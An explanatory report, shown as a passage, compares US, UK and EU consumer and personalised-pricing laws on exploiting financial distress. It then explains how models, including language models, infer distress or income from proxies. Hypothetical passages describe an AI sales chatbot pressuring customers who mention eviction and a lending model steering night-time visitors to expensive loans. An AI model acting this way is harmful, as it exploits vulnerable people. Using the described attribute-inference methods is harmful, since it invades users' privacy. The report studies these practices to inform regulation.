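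*American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985) shows how the test works for people short of money. In the case, the lending industry challenged a 1984 FTC rule that banned several terms in consumer credit contracts. One of these terms let lenders claim a borrower's household goods, such as furniture and clothes, as security for a loan that wasn't used to buy them. The goods usually had little resale value, so the lender gained mainly from the threat to seize them, which could frighten a family into paying this debt before the rent or agreeing to a worse loan.

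The main dispute was whether borrowers could reasonably have avoided the injury by reading their contracts and paying on time. The FTC had found that lenders' standard contracts gave people little chance to shop for better terms, and that most borrowers defaulted because of events such as unemployment or illness. The appeals court in Washington accepted these findings and upheld the rule. The court applied the 1980 policy statement, whose three conditions Congress later wrote into the statute with little change.

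The decision helps borrowers whose trouble began after they signed. Most of the hypothetical lender's customers are already in trouble when they arrive, and the lender would argue that they could avoid the overcharge by visiting a competitor's website. Whether that argument succeeds depends on which practice the FTC challenged. It would have some force if the FTC challenged the price, which is on the page, but borrowers could not reasonably avoid the hiding of the cheap loan if they had no sign of it.

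The same choice affects the third condition. A fast loan can prevent an eviction, which counts as a benefit if the FTC wants to stop the lending, but not if it wants to stop the lender hiding the cheaper loan. Suppose the fast loan costs £40 more than the cheap one. Of the 30 night-time visitors who take it, the 18 who would have preferred the cheap loan lose £720 in total. The 12 who want the fast loan gain nothing from the hiding, because they could choose it on a page that showed both. The lender's higher profit might count as a benefit if it led to lower prices for other customers, but the lender would have to show that it did.

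The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, applies the same three-part test, but it has changed its position on how much borrowers must understand to be able to avoid an injury. In 2017 it issued a rule that deemed it unfair and abusive to make payday loans without checking whether people could repay them, partly because borrowers often failed to foresee how long they would stay in debt. In 2020, under a new director, the CFPB revoked that part of the rule. It decided that people could reasonably avoid the injury if they understood in general terms that such loans carry a significant risk of long periods in debt.

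Allcott and colleagues' Indiana study supports the later position for experienced borrowers, but not for the least experienced, who underestimated their chance of borrowing again. The study did not test whether people can protect themselves when a lender shows them a different page from the one everyone else sees.

### The US abusiveness test

The CFPB can also act against abusive practices, which Congress defined in 2010 at 12 USC 5531(d). A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term of a financial product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of the following:

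- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using the product
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests

This comes closest, of the consumer laws covered here, to the philosophers' definition of exploitation as taking unfair advantage. The statute doesn't require substantial injury, and it doesn't expressly allow the firm to argue in its defence that the practice's benefits outweighed its harms. The second item on the list can also protect someone who fully understands the deal. A borrower who knows that £80 is too much, but must pay the rent by morning and can find no other lender, has no practical way to protect their interests.

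In 2014 the payday lender ACE Cash Express paid $10 million to settle CFPB charges that included abusive conduct. According to the CFPB, debt collectors used threats and a false sense of urgency to push overdue borrowers into new loans with new fees, although these borrowers had already shown they couldn't repay. A diagram in ACE's training manual showed the process as a circle: the customer borrows, runs out of money and can't pay, ACE offers to refinance or extend the loan, and the customer applies again. In the CFPB's view, ACE took unreasonable advantage of its customers' inability to protect their interests.

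The ACE case involved human collectors, threats and customers whom the firm knew to be in default, and the website has none of these. Because the company settled, no court decided where unreasonable advantage begins. If an automated system learned to offer renewals when people were least able to refuse, an authority could fairly compare it with the circle in the manual. The system's renewal data might show the same pattern even though its designers never drew it.

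"Unreasonable" is the hardest word in the test to apply. Congress barred the CFPB from setting a general limit on interest rates, so the agency can't call a loan abusive merely because it is expensive. It would do better to compare the lender's offers to similar customers. If the lender charges one of them an extra £28 because they show signs of desperation, that £28 is a direct measure of the advantage taken.

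The CFPB has issued two policy statements on the abusiveness test since 2020 and withdrawn both. In January 2020 it said it would generally bring abusiveness cases only where harm to consumers outweighed the benefits, but it rescinded that statement in 2021. In April 2023 it interpreted the test broadly, requiring no proof of substantial injury and accepting that consumers could be unable to protect their interests because they lacked practical alternatives. It withdrew that statement in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

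Firms therefore have the statute and earlier cases to guide them, but no current policy statement. The withdrawal didn't narrow the law, which state attorneys general can also enforce, but it removed the clearest official support for applying the test to a lender that takes advantage of people who can't borrow elsewhere. The agency also became far less active in 2025. Its acting director halted much of its work in February and then tried to dismiss most of its staff, which led to a long court fight. In July, Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half.

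### Foreseeable harm in the UK

UK law retains much of the EU approach. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices have applied since 6 April 2025, still judges most practices by the average consumer. But it broadens the exception for vulnerable groups to include people made vulnerable by their circumstances. Unlike the EU's proposed wording, the Act does not require those circumstances to be grave enough to impair a person's judgment.

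A lender must also follow the rules of the FCA, which has long required credit promotions to be clear, fair and not misleading. Since July 2023, the FCA's broader Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its three general rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives.

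Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm, acting reasonably, could have predicted it, even if nobody at the firm in question did. The rule covers omissions as well as actions, and a firm can cause harm through its role in designing or distributing a product that another company sells. If a lender's records show that borrowers who arrive after midnight renew more often and miss more payments, a prudent lender would notice after a few months and change what its system shows them. The Duty also requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers, including those with characteristics of vulnerability, get worse results than others.

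The Duty has no threshold of significance and no test of whether the average consumer would have chosen differently. Its main limit is that firms don't have to protect customers from every bad result. A firm has not broken the rule if a risk is inherent in the product and the firm reasonably believes that the customer understood and accepted it. The lender could use this to defend the cost of a fast loan, but it would have more trouble arguing that hiding a cheaper loan is an inherent risk.

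The rule on good faith is closer to a ban on exploitation. Under the accompanying guidance, a firm acts in bad faith if, for example, it takes advantage of a customer's circumstances, such as a characteristic of vulnerability, in a way that is likely to cause them detriment. Under the FCA's vulnerability guidance, a person in financial distress has such a characteristic even if their judgment is sound. The rule therefore protects a well-informed borrower with no alternatives in a way that the EU's Directive does not.

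The UK also caps the price of high-cost short-term credit. Interest and fees can't exceed 0.8% of the loan per day, and the total cost can't exceed the amount borrowed. On a £200 loan for 30 days, the limit is 0.008 × £200 × 30 = £48. The cap would prohibit the £80 fee in the earlier example, but also the £52 fee that only covered the lender's costs. With a £48 fee and costs of £14 per loan, the lender breaks even when (1 − *p*) × £248 = £214, so it would lose money on any group in which more than about 14% of borrowers repaid nothing.

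The cap protects people from the highest prices, and probably leaves some of the riskiest borrowers unable to get a loan. It doesn't prevent exploitation below the limit. A lender could charge £48 to a desperate person whose risk of default was only 2%, although a fee of about £18 would cover its costs. The cap permits the extra £30, and the FCA would have to rely on the Duty to challenge it.

### The tests compared

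| Test | Who is protected | Conduct caught | Harm required | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general clause | The average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group | Practices that lack professional diligence and distort decisions | None beyond the distorted decision | No |
| EU aggressive practices | The same | Harassment, coercion and undue influence | None beyond a decision made under pressure | No, but awareness of a grave misfortune counts against the trader |
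| Digital Fairness Act, Article 12 (proposed) | Minors, and people whose special-category data the trader uses | Advertising based on profiling | None | Knowledge matters for minors |
| Consumer Credit Directive | People who borrow as consumers | Undisclosed automated personalisation, lending without a check on finances, unrequested credit | None | No |
| US unfairness | All consumers | Any practice that meets the three conditions | Substantial injury, which can be small losses to many people | No |
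| US abusiveness | Users of consumer financial products | Interfering with understanding, or taking unreasonable advantage | None in the statute | The statute doesn't require it |
| UK Consumer Duty | Retail customers of financial firms | Acts and omissions that cause foreseeable harm | Foreseeable harm of any size | No, a prudent firm's foresight is the standard |

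## Laws against personalised pricing

An authority applying consumer law usually has to prove that a practice was unfair or abusive, and the AI Act also requires proof of a listed vulnerability and significant harm. Several US states and cities have chosen a simpler rule for personalised pricing, which means using data about a person to set their price. They either require sellers to disclose the practice or ban it, whoever the customer is. Critics call it surveillance pricing, and New York's lawmakers have adopted that name.

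Personalised pricing differs from dynamic pricing, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). A dynamic price changes over time but is the same for everyone at any given moment, like a taxi fare that goes up for all passengers when it rains. A fare that goes up only for passengers with low phone batteries is personalised.

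### New York's disclosure law

Since November 2025, New York State has required businesses to put a notice beside any price that an algorithm sets using a consumer's personal data. The notice must read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law defines personal data as any data that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device, so a browsing record counts even if nothing about income can be inferred from it. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a New York State Senate bill that would replace the law, includes the law's text.

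The notice doesn't show which data the algorithm used or whether the customer is paying more or less than others. The law also exempts insurers and any financial institution covered by federal financial privacy rules. A company like the hypothetical lender would almost certainly be exempt, so New Yorkers may get a notice about a personalised price for shoes but not for a loan.

The state's attorney general must send an offending business a letter and give it time to comply before going to court. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued that the compulsory notice violated retailers' freedom of speech, but a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed its case in October 2025.

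### The ban New York's legislature passed

In June 2026 the state legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice with a ban. It defines surveillance pricing as pricing in which an algorithm uses personal data, completely or in part, to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. Businesses could not set prices this way, advertise such prices, or collect or sell personal data for this purpose. A taxi app could still calculate the length of a trip or measure local supply and demand using a location the passenger knowingly shared.

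If a shop charged some customers £80 and others £52 for the same thing, its pricing software and the data fed into it would be enough evidence for the attorney general to win a case, unless an exemption applied. The attorney general would not have to show that anyone was poor, that the shop meant to exploit them or that they suffered serious harm.

How the bill applies to loans is less clear. It keeps the exemption for insurers but replaces the one for financial institutions with a narrower one, for prices based "in whole or in part on an evaluation of creditworthiness". The hypothetical lender's model predicts who will accept a loan, not who will repay it, so a £28 surcharge on desperate borrowers wouldn't obviously qualify. But the lender could use both predictions to set one price and argue that the price was based "in part" on creditworthiness. The clause also refers to data from credit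 reports, and it is unclear whether that condition limits the whole exemption or only refusals to lend.

New York's surveillance pricing bill would raise the maximum penalty to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and the attorney general could sue without sending a warning letter. If a court treated 1,000 overcharged customers as 1,000 violations, the business could owe almost $20 million. Customers could not sue, because lawmakers removed that option before passing the bill, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026).

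Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by 13 November, as Smalley reported. She has until the end of 2026 to act, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026). Supporters fear that she will sign it only with amendments that weaken it. The bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law, or at the end of June 2027 if she signed it on the last day of the year.

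### Other state and city laws

Most of the other bans are narrower than New York's bill or have yet to take effect. The table below draws on two law firms' summaries, both called *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, by Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026) and by Genn, DiResta and Williford (2026). The details for New York City come from *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) and *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the bill.

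| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to set higher food prices | In effect since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not personalise prices, and other businesses must disclose it | Passed in May 2026, effective date reported differently |
| New Jersey | Sellers may not personalise prices for groceries | Signed on 23 July 2026, takes effect on 1 August 2027 |
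| Seattle | Ban on surveillance pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Businesses may not use algorithms and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature on 17 November |

Connecticut's law takes effect in July 2027 according to Lent and colleagues, but in October 2026 according to Genn and colleagues, who describe it only as a disclosure requirement. New Jersey's law is the first state statute to let customers sue over a personalised price.

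The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a bill that would let the city fine a business up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks its rule. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the bill. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law without the mayor's signature unless the mayor vetoes it within 30 days.

California has also considered a ban. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed a bill in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), but EPIC's November list of places with bans did not include California. Meanwhile, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened investigations under an existing privacy law, according to Genn and colleagues. His theory is that companies that use customers' data to set prices may be exceeding the purposes they disclosed when they collected it.

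### When a discount works like a surcharge

Suppose a shop charges 85 for an item and adds a surcharge of 15 for people in financial distress. If the shop instead raised the price to 100 and gave everyone else a discount of 15, both groups would pay the same as before. A law that forbids the surcharge but exempts discounts might permit the second version.

Maryland's ban covers personal data used to set *higher* prices, so a case could depend on which price counts as the ordinary one. If it is the highest price a shop charges, the shop can say that nobody pays more than the ordinary price. New York City exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", in the words of a council press release that Smalley quotes. The protection for people in distress will depend on what the city accepts as a bona fide discount.

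New York State's bill deals with the problem in more detail. It starts from a reference price, which the seller must have offered openly to the public for a substantial and recent period. A seller can then give personal discounts only on certain grounds:

- membership of a loyalty or rewards scheme with published terms
- membership of a broad group, such as veterans or teachers, which the customer has volunteered
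- the customer's past purchases from that seller, as long as the seller doesn't combine them with other personal data

Any other discount that depends on personal data counts as surveillance pricing. The shop would break the rule if it took 15 off for everyone whose browsing showed no sign of distress. The shop would have to disclose the conditions of any permitted discount and offer it to every customer who met them.

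A seller could still use purchase history to get a similar result. Suppose a company selling prepaid phone credit sets the price at 100 and gives a discount of 15 to customers who top up no more than once a week. People who can afford only small, frequent top-ups would pay the full price. The company would have disclosed the condition and applied it equally to everyone, but knowing the condition doesn't help someone who can never afford a larger top-up. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that supported the bill, wanted limits on profiling from purchase history and wanted sellers to publish their discounted prices.

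Businesses complain that the rules for discounts are too strict. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gave the example of a shopper who leaves a winter coat in an online basket and later gets an email offering an extra 10% off. It was objecting to an earlier version of the bill, but that offer would probably still be illegal under the final text, because an abandoned basket is not a past purchase. Uber similarly objected that the city's bill would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers. Julie Menin, the city council's speaker, replied that the bill would not affect discounts.

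The coat discount works the same way as the shop's discount, though it seems harmless. Shoppers who can put off buying get 10% off, and someone who needs a coat tonight pays the full price.

Banning every personal discount would hurt some poor customers. Suppose an item costs £40 to supply, 60 customers would pay up to £100 for it, and 40 low earners would pay no more than £60. If the shop must set a single price, its profit is £3,600 at £100 (60 × £60) and £2,000 at £60 (100 × £20), so it charges £100 and the low earners go without. If it could charge the low earners £60 and the other customers £100, it would make £4,400 and everyone could buy the item.

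Now suppose that 10 people in distress would pay up to £100 because they need the item at once, and 90 others would pay up to £85. The best single price is £85, which earns £4,500, so a ban on personalised prices saves each person in distress £15. A single price helps people who would pay more because their need is urgent, but hurts people who would buy only at a lower price. New York State's bill partly solves the second problem by allowing discounts for people who volunteer that they belong to a broad group. The bill's examples of such groups don't include low earners, but the list is open-ended, so a shop could probably offer a discount to anyone who showed proof of receiving benefits.

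### Disclosure under federal law

No federal statute specifically bans personalised pricing. On 19 August 2026, the FTC published the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*, which explains how it would apply its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It concedes that Congress has not given it the authority to prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. But where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, it expects a business to disclose clearly:

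1. that the price is personalised
2. the basis for the personalisation
3. the types of data used

Describing a price only as "specially selected" would not be enough, but a notice could be if it accurately stated that the price reflected the customer's willingness to pay, as estimated from earlier purchases on the same account. This goes further than New York's notice, because customers who know which data the seller used can try to avoid its use, for instance by browsing privately or shopping elsewhere.

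Several of the FTC's examples involve people who are less able than others to refuse a high price. In one, a food delivery company charges more to customers who seem unable to leave home, and in another, a hotel charges more because its data suggest the guest is travelling to a funeral. The FTC objects to these prices when the business hasn't adequately disclosed them, but takes no position on whether some personalised prices are unfair even with full disclosure. A mourner who read an accurate notice would know why the room was expensive, but would still need somewhere to stay. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans* (2026) argues that the agency should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers control over how businesses use it in pricing.

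The FTC treats credit and insurance separately because their prices have to reflect each customer's risk. That justifies a higher fee for borrowers who are more likely to default, but not an extra £28 for borrowers who seem desperate. The FTC also regards misleading customers about the basis of a price as potentially deceptive, and borrowers who expect their fee to reflect only their risk could be misled in this way. Its reasoning could therefore apply to the hypothetical lender even though borrowers don't expect everyone to pay the same.

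Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and the public had until 18 September to comment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). No final version had appeared by early December. Even a final statement would not bind anyone, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a business had broken an existing law.

### Europe's narrower rule

EU law already requires most online traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, and the Consumer Credit Directive has a similar rule for loan offers. Article 13 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would go further for vulnerable consumers by banning harmful prices based on profiling. An authority would have to decide who was vulnerable and whether the price was harmful, neither of which New York's bill requires. The authority might also have trouble applying Article 13's standard of "reasonable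 certainty" if the trader, like the hypothetical lender, held no financial data.

A rule about harm to vulnerable people helps when a seller disguises a surcharge as a discount, because it gives an authority a reason to look at what people actually paid. If people in distress pay 100 and everyone else pays 85, the people in distress are worse off by the same amount whichever price the shop calls normal.

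The European Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act apply the same idea to insurance, which New York exempts. In one example, an AI system exploits people's economic situation to charge lower earners more for insurance, which can leave them unable to afford adequate cover. Not every higher premium for a lower earner is illegal. Suppose two drivers each have expected claims of £400 a year, and an insurer charges one £500 and the other, a lower earner, £580 because its model predicts that this driver won't shop around. Risk can't explain the extra £80. If the lower earner's expected claims were £480, the same premium could reflect the cost of insuring them. Under the AI Act, an authority could examine the insurer's prices, but it would also have to show material distortion and significant harm.

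### Who gains and who loses

The best-known field evidence comes from Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They worked with ZipRecruiter, a US recruitment website that sells subscriptions to employers. The company showed new customers randomly chosen prices, and Dubé and Misra used machine learning to predict from customers' characteristics how each would respond to a given price. They then calculated a personalised price for each type of customer and tested these prices in a second experiment.

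Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers were better off, but customers as a whole lost. This can happen if those who pay more lose larger amounts than the others gain. For example, if 60 customers each save £10 and 40 each pay £20 more, the group loses £200 overall.

This is good evidence that personalised pricing can benefit a majority of customers, but it is little evidence of how it affects people in financial distress. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and the personalised prices were compared with a single price well above the one the company had been charging. A consumer in distress might get a lower price because they have little money, or a higher one because they can't wait. The experiment didn't test which effect would be stronger.

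Competition also affects who gains. The FTC notes that rivals normally limit how much a firm can charge. But it cites research by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou (2024) in which consumers can be worse off when only some firms can personalise prices than when all or none can. The agency concludes from the limited research so far that consumers become less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated.

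Nobody knows how common personalised pricing is. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that supply pricing software or advice to describe their services. In January 2025 it published initial findings that these services could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets, and that the companies had at least 250 clients between them. A client may buy pricing software without using all these data to set individual prices, so Genn and colleagues overstate the findings when they write that the study confirmed surveillance pricing to be widespread. In August 2026 the FTC wrote that the extent of personalised pricing "is not well understood". In October it ordered nine companies, which it described as airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms, to provide more information (FTC 2026).

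An experiment published in December 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why prices differ. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, asked 437 volunteers in four US cities to look up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. In each test, the volunteers chose the same shop at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. The New York State Senate (2026) cited the experiment when it announced that it had passed its bill.

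Everyone in the study checked prices at the same time, so ordinary changes over time can't explain the differences, but the study can't show that Instacart based the prices on personal data. The company denied doing so, described the differences as price tests, and stopped the tests later that month. If Instacart showed people prices at random, New York State's ban would not have covered the tests, because the bill applies only when an algorithm uses personal data to offer different prices. However, a seller could use a random test to learn which kinds of customer will tolerate a higher price, as ZipRecruiter did, and the ban would apply once the seller acted on the results.

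### What a pricing law doesn't cover

Saunders doubts that personalised pricing is very common among mainstream retailers, and thinks shoppers would struggle to notice it because they see only the prices shown to them. Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave firms other ways to profit from distress, since they can treat customers differently without changing any prices.

A lender can exploit financial vulnerability without personalising its prices. For example, it could buy a list of people behind on their rent and send them all an advertisement for the same £80 loan it offers to everyone. New York State's bill forbids advertising that uses surveillance pricing, but this lender personalises only the choice of audience. It could also time the advertisement to arrive the day before payday. Similarly, a sales chatbot can quote everyone the same fee but put more pressure on customers who mention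 an eviction.

A firm can also charge everyone the same high price and deal only with people who have no alternative. If every customer is desperate and pays £80 for a loan that should cost £52, there is no price difference for the law to forbid. Only a price cap, such as the UK's for short-term credit, would prevent the overcharging.

Pricing laws are also weak against steering, in which a firm uses personal data to decide which products to show someone, because each product could still cost the same for everyone. The FTC's 2025 findings gave the hypothetical example of a shop that identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results.

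The hypothetical lender steers its customers in the same way. It could publish separate prices for the fast loan and the cheap one, and charge everyone those prices. It would argue that the loans are different products, so the ban on charging different prices for the same service didn't apply. Its model could then keep showing night-time visitors only the fast, expensive loan.

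## How models infer financial distress from other data

The hypothetical lender never asks about income or debts, but the data that it does collect carry much of the same information.

### Why deleting income doesn't remove it

Being short of money changes what people do. They keep a phone for longer, move to a cheaper area, look up what happens when rent is late, or lie awake worrying. These changes leave traces in data that doesn't appear to be about money, and the traces remain even if a lender deletes the income column from its records.

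Training gives weight to any input that helps predict the outcome, in this case whether a visitor accepts an expensive loan. Suppose people on low incomes accept the loan more often and also tend to have old phones. While the model has income data, the age of the phone adds little to the prediction and gets little weight. If the lender deletes income from the training data, the age of the phone becomes one of the best substitutes left and gets more weight. Deleting a sensitive column can therefore make a model depend more on proxies.

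The lender could also delete the proxies, but almost everything it records is related to distress to some degree. To remove them all, it would have to delete the phone, postcode, time and browsing data, which would leave it without a model.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose 10,000 people visit the lender's site and 10% of them are in financial distress. Three signals are more common among those people than among everyone else:

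| Signal | People in distress | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Visit after midnight | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Recent reading about rent arrears | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |

Before anything is known about a visitor, the odds of distress are 1 to 9. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each signal multiplies the odds by its ratio. This simple version requires the signals to be independent within each group, so that among people in distress, for example, those with old phones are no more likely than the rest to visit at night. For a visitor with all three signals, the odds are

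1/9 × 3 × 2 × 2.5 = 15/9

Odds of 15 to 9 are a probability of 15/24, or 62.5%. The old phone alone raises the probability from 10% to 25%, adding the late visit raises it to 40%, and adding the reading about arrears raises it to 62.5%. No signal on its own would raise it above 25%.

Counting visitors gives the same answer. Of the 1,000 visitors in distress, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 120 show all three signals. Of the 9,000 others, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 9,000 = 72 do. So 120 of the 192 visitors who show all three signals are in distress.

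That leaves 880 people in distress who don't show all three signals. If the lender showed the expensive loan to anyone with at least two signals, it would reach 500 of the 1,000 people in distress, along with 936 others. About 35% of this larger audience would be in distress. The lender could then correctly say that most people who saw the expensive loan were not in distress, even though a visitor in distress was almost five times as likely to see it as one who was not.

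Real signals usually overlap. People with old phones may also tend to visit late at night, for reasons unconnected with money. Suppose that among visitors with old phones, late visits are only 1.2 times as common for people in distress as for others. The late visit then multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, and the final odds are 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. If the late visit added no information, the probability would be about 45%. Signals can also reinforce each other. Reading about eviction at two in the morning may be stronger evidence of distress than the topic and the hour would suggest separately. A trained model doesn't need to assume independence, because it can fit the combinations that occur in past data if it has enough examples of each.

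### What language models infer from searches, posts and advertisements

Recent studies of language models have mostly tested whether the models can infer income. Income is related to financial distress but isn't the same, because a well-paid person can be months behind on rent.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They also had the Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian participants, who had reported their monthly incomes. After filtering out messages in which people described themselves, they asked Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to place each of the 212 in one of four income bands. The model's weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken classifications, was 0.56 using ChatGPT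 messages and 0.62 using Google searches.

Income was one of the hardest traits to infer. The scores are hard to interpret because the comparison has no baseline for income, such as the score from always guessing the most common band. The filter screened for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so some direct remarks about money may have stayed in. The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary searches and conversations contain information about income, but it doesn't show how much. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and Zaman and Garimella accept that stronger models might find more.

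Models often don't need to infer users' finances, because users describe them in their messages. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection contained personal information, and roughly 6% of those, or 25,000 messages, were mainly about wealth or pay. A sales chatbot with access to a customer's message history could read such details directly.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It associated technical questions with male users, misclassified half of the women as men, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. If models infer distress in a similar way, they will be best at finding people who write the way their training data suggest poor people write. They might miss an accountant with gambling debts, or wrongly classify a thrifty student as desperate, so that the student gets an expensive loan.

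Even the advertisements people see carry some information about them. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of more than 435,000 advertisements that 891 Australians had seen on Facebook. The model identified people's employment status 62% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing full-time work. It chose the right income band out of 12 only 9% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common band.

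Chen and colleagues point out that the model's income guesses were near misses, on average 2.7 bands from the truth, compared with 4.1 for guesses drawn at random from census figures. But always guessing the most common band would have been only 3.1 bands out, so the advertisements improved the estimate by about a third of a band. In a smaller test on 100 browsing sessions, newer models such as GPT-5 were no better at estimating income than the older GPT-4o, probably because a person's advertisements reveal little about exactly what they earn.

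*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how remarks about rent, part-time work and budgeting in someone's posts can each seem harmless but together indicate the person's income. The paper's system breaks a user's posts into a network of linked facts, searches it for evidence about one trait at a time, and records which posts support each conclusion. On a test set of invented users, it was right 87% of the time across eight traits, including income.

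For these invented users, the posts that the system cited were enough on their own to recover the trait 58% of the time, compared with 5% for the same number of randomly chosen posts. So the information is usually concentrated in a few posts, and someone could hide much of it by rewriting those. Invented users probably make the task easier, because whoever writes their posts has to supply the clues. Khan and colleagues tested only age and sex on real Reddit users.

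These studies build on work by Staab and colleagues, who showed a few years ago that a language model could infer income, location and education from online comments in a single pass. The technique takes very little skill. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reproduces a prompt adapted from that work that asks the model to play "a guessing game" and give its three best guesses.

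In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, however, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) found that language models have difficulty inferring a user's social characteristics from a single conversation, and that their advice differed only minimally between social groups. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice best, and topics served partly as proxies for groups. These findings are compatible with the other results if models need a long record to infer much about a person. A first-time visitor who asks a chatbot one vague question about repayments reveals much less than a customer whose messages go back a year.

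### Predicting default from a phone and an email address

The best evidence about the kind of data the hypothetical lender uses comes from *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018), which analysed about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop. The shop delivered goods first and asked for payment within 14 days. If a customer ignored three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, and the researchers counted this as a default. They tried to predict defaults from details that any website can record, such as the device, the email provider and the time of day.

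Overall, 0.94% of customers with a credit score defaulted. The rate varied widely with these details:

| Customers | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Used a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Used a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Used Android | 1.79% |
| Had an address with T-Online, a premium provider | 0.51% |
| Had a Yahoo address | 1.96% |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |

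Combining details separated customers further. Among Android users with Yahoo addresses, 4.30% defaulted, compared with 0.36% of Apple computer users with T-Online addresses. If the Android and Yahoo signals were independent, multiplying their separate effects would give a default rate of about 3.7%. The actual rate was slightly higher, so the two signals apparently overlapped very little. Other signals did overlap, since customers were more likely to use phones when shopping late at night. But phone type and night-time ordering both still predicted default strongly when the researchers analysed all the details together.

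To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A credit bureau's score, based on people's borrowing and payment history, was right 68.3% of the time, and the website's details alone were right 69.6% of the time. Together they were right 73.6% of the time. The two sources were almost unrelated, so the website's details added information that the credit score lacked. They also helped to predict later changes in the score, which suggests that they might reveal some people's money troubles before the credit score does.

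A default doesn't prove distress, though. Berg and colleagues report that 10% to 15% of the defaults were fraud, and other customers may have been disputing a bill. The company had also turned away people whose predicted risk was above 10%, so the data leave out many of the people in the worst financial trouble. Even among Android users with Yahoo addresses, more than 95% paid. A firm can learn little about any one person from these details, but they are very useful for sorting thousands of people by average risk, which is all it needs to raise its profits.

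Predictions like these can also help people. The study found that they worked about as well for customers with no credit score, so a shop could use them to sell on credit to people it would otherwise refuse. According to the abstract of the published version, *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), using the details affects access to credit and reduces defaults.

### Labels, scores and unlabelled patterns

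A firm's system can hold information about distress in several forms. One is an explicit label, which is a category in someone's record, such as "in arrears" or the data brokers' "Credit Crunched: City Families". A firm may get the label from the customer or infer it. For example, *πCreds* (2026) tests models by giving them a list of a person's purchases and asking them to reply only with a number from 1 to 6 for household income. A lender that stored that number would have a label.

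A predicted score is an estimate such as the 62.5% in the example above. The lender would have to build a model for this purpose and train it on people whose finances the lender knew. If an authority found the score in the lender's files, it would know the lender had set out to predict distress, but the authority would still have to find out how the lender used the prediction.

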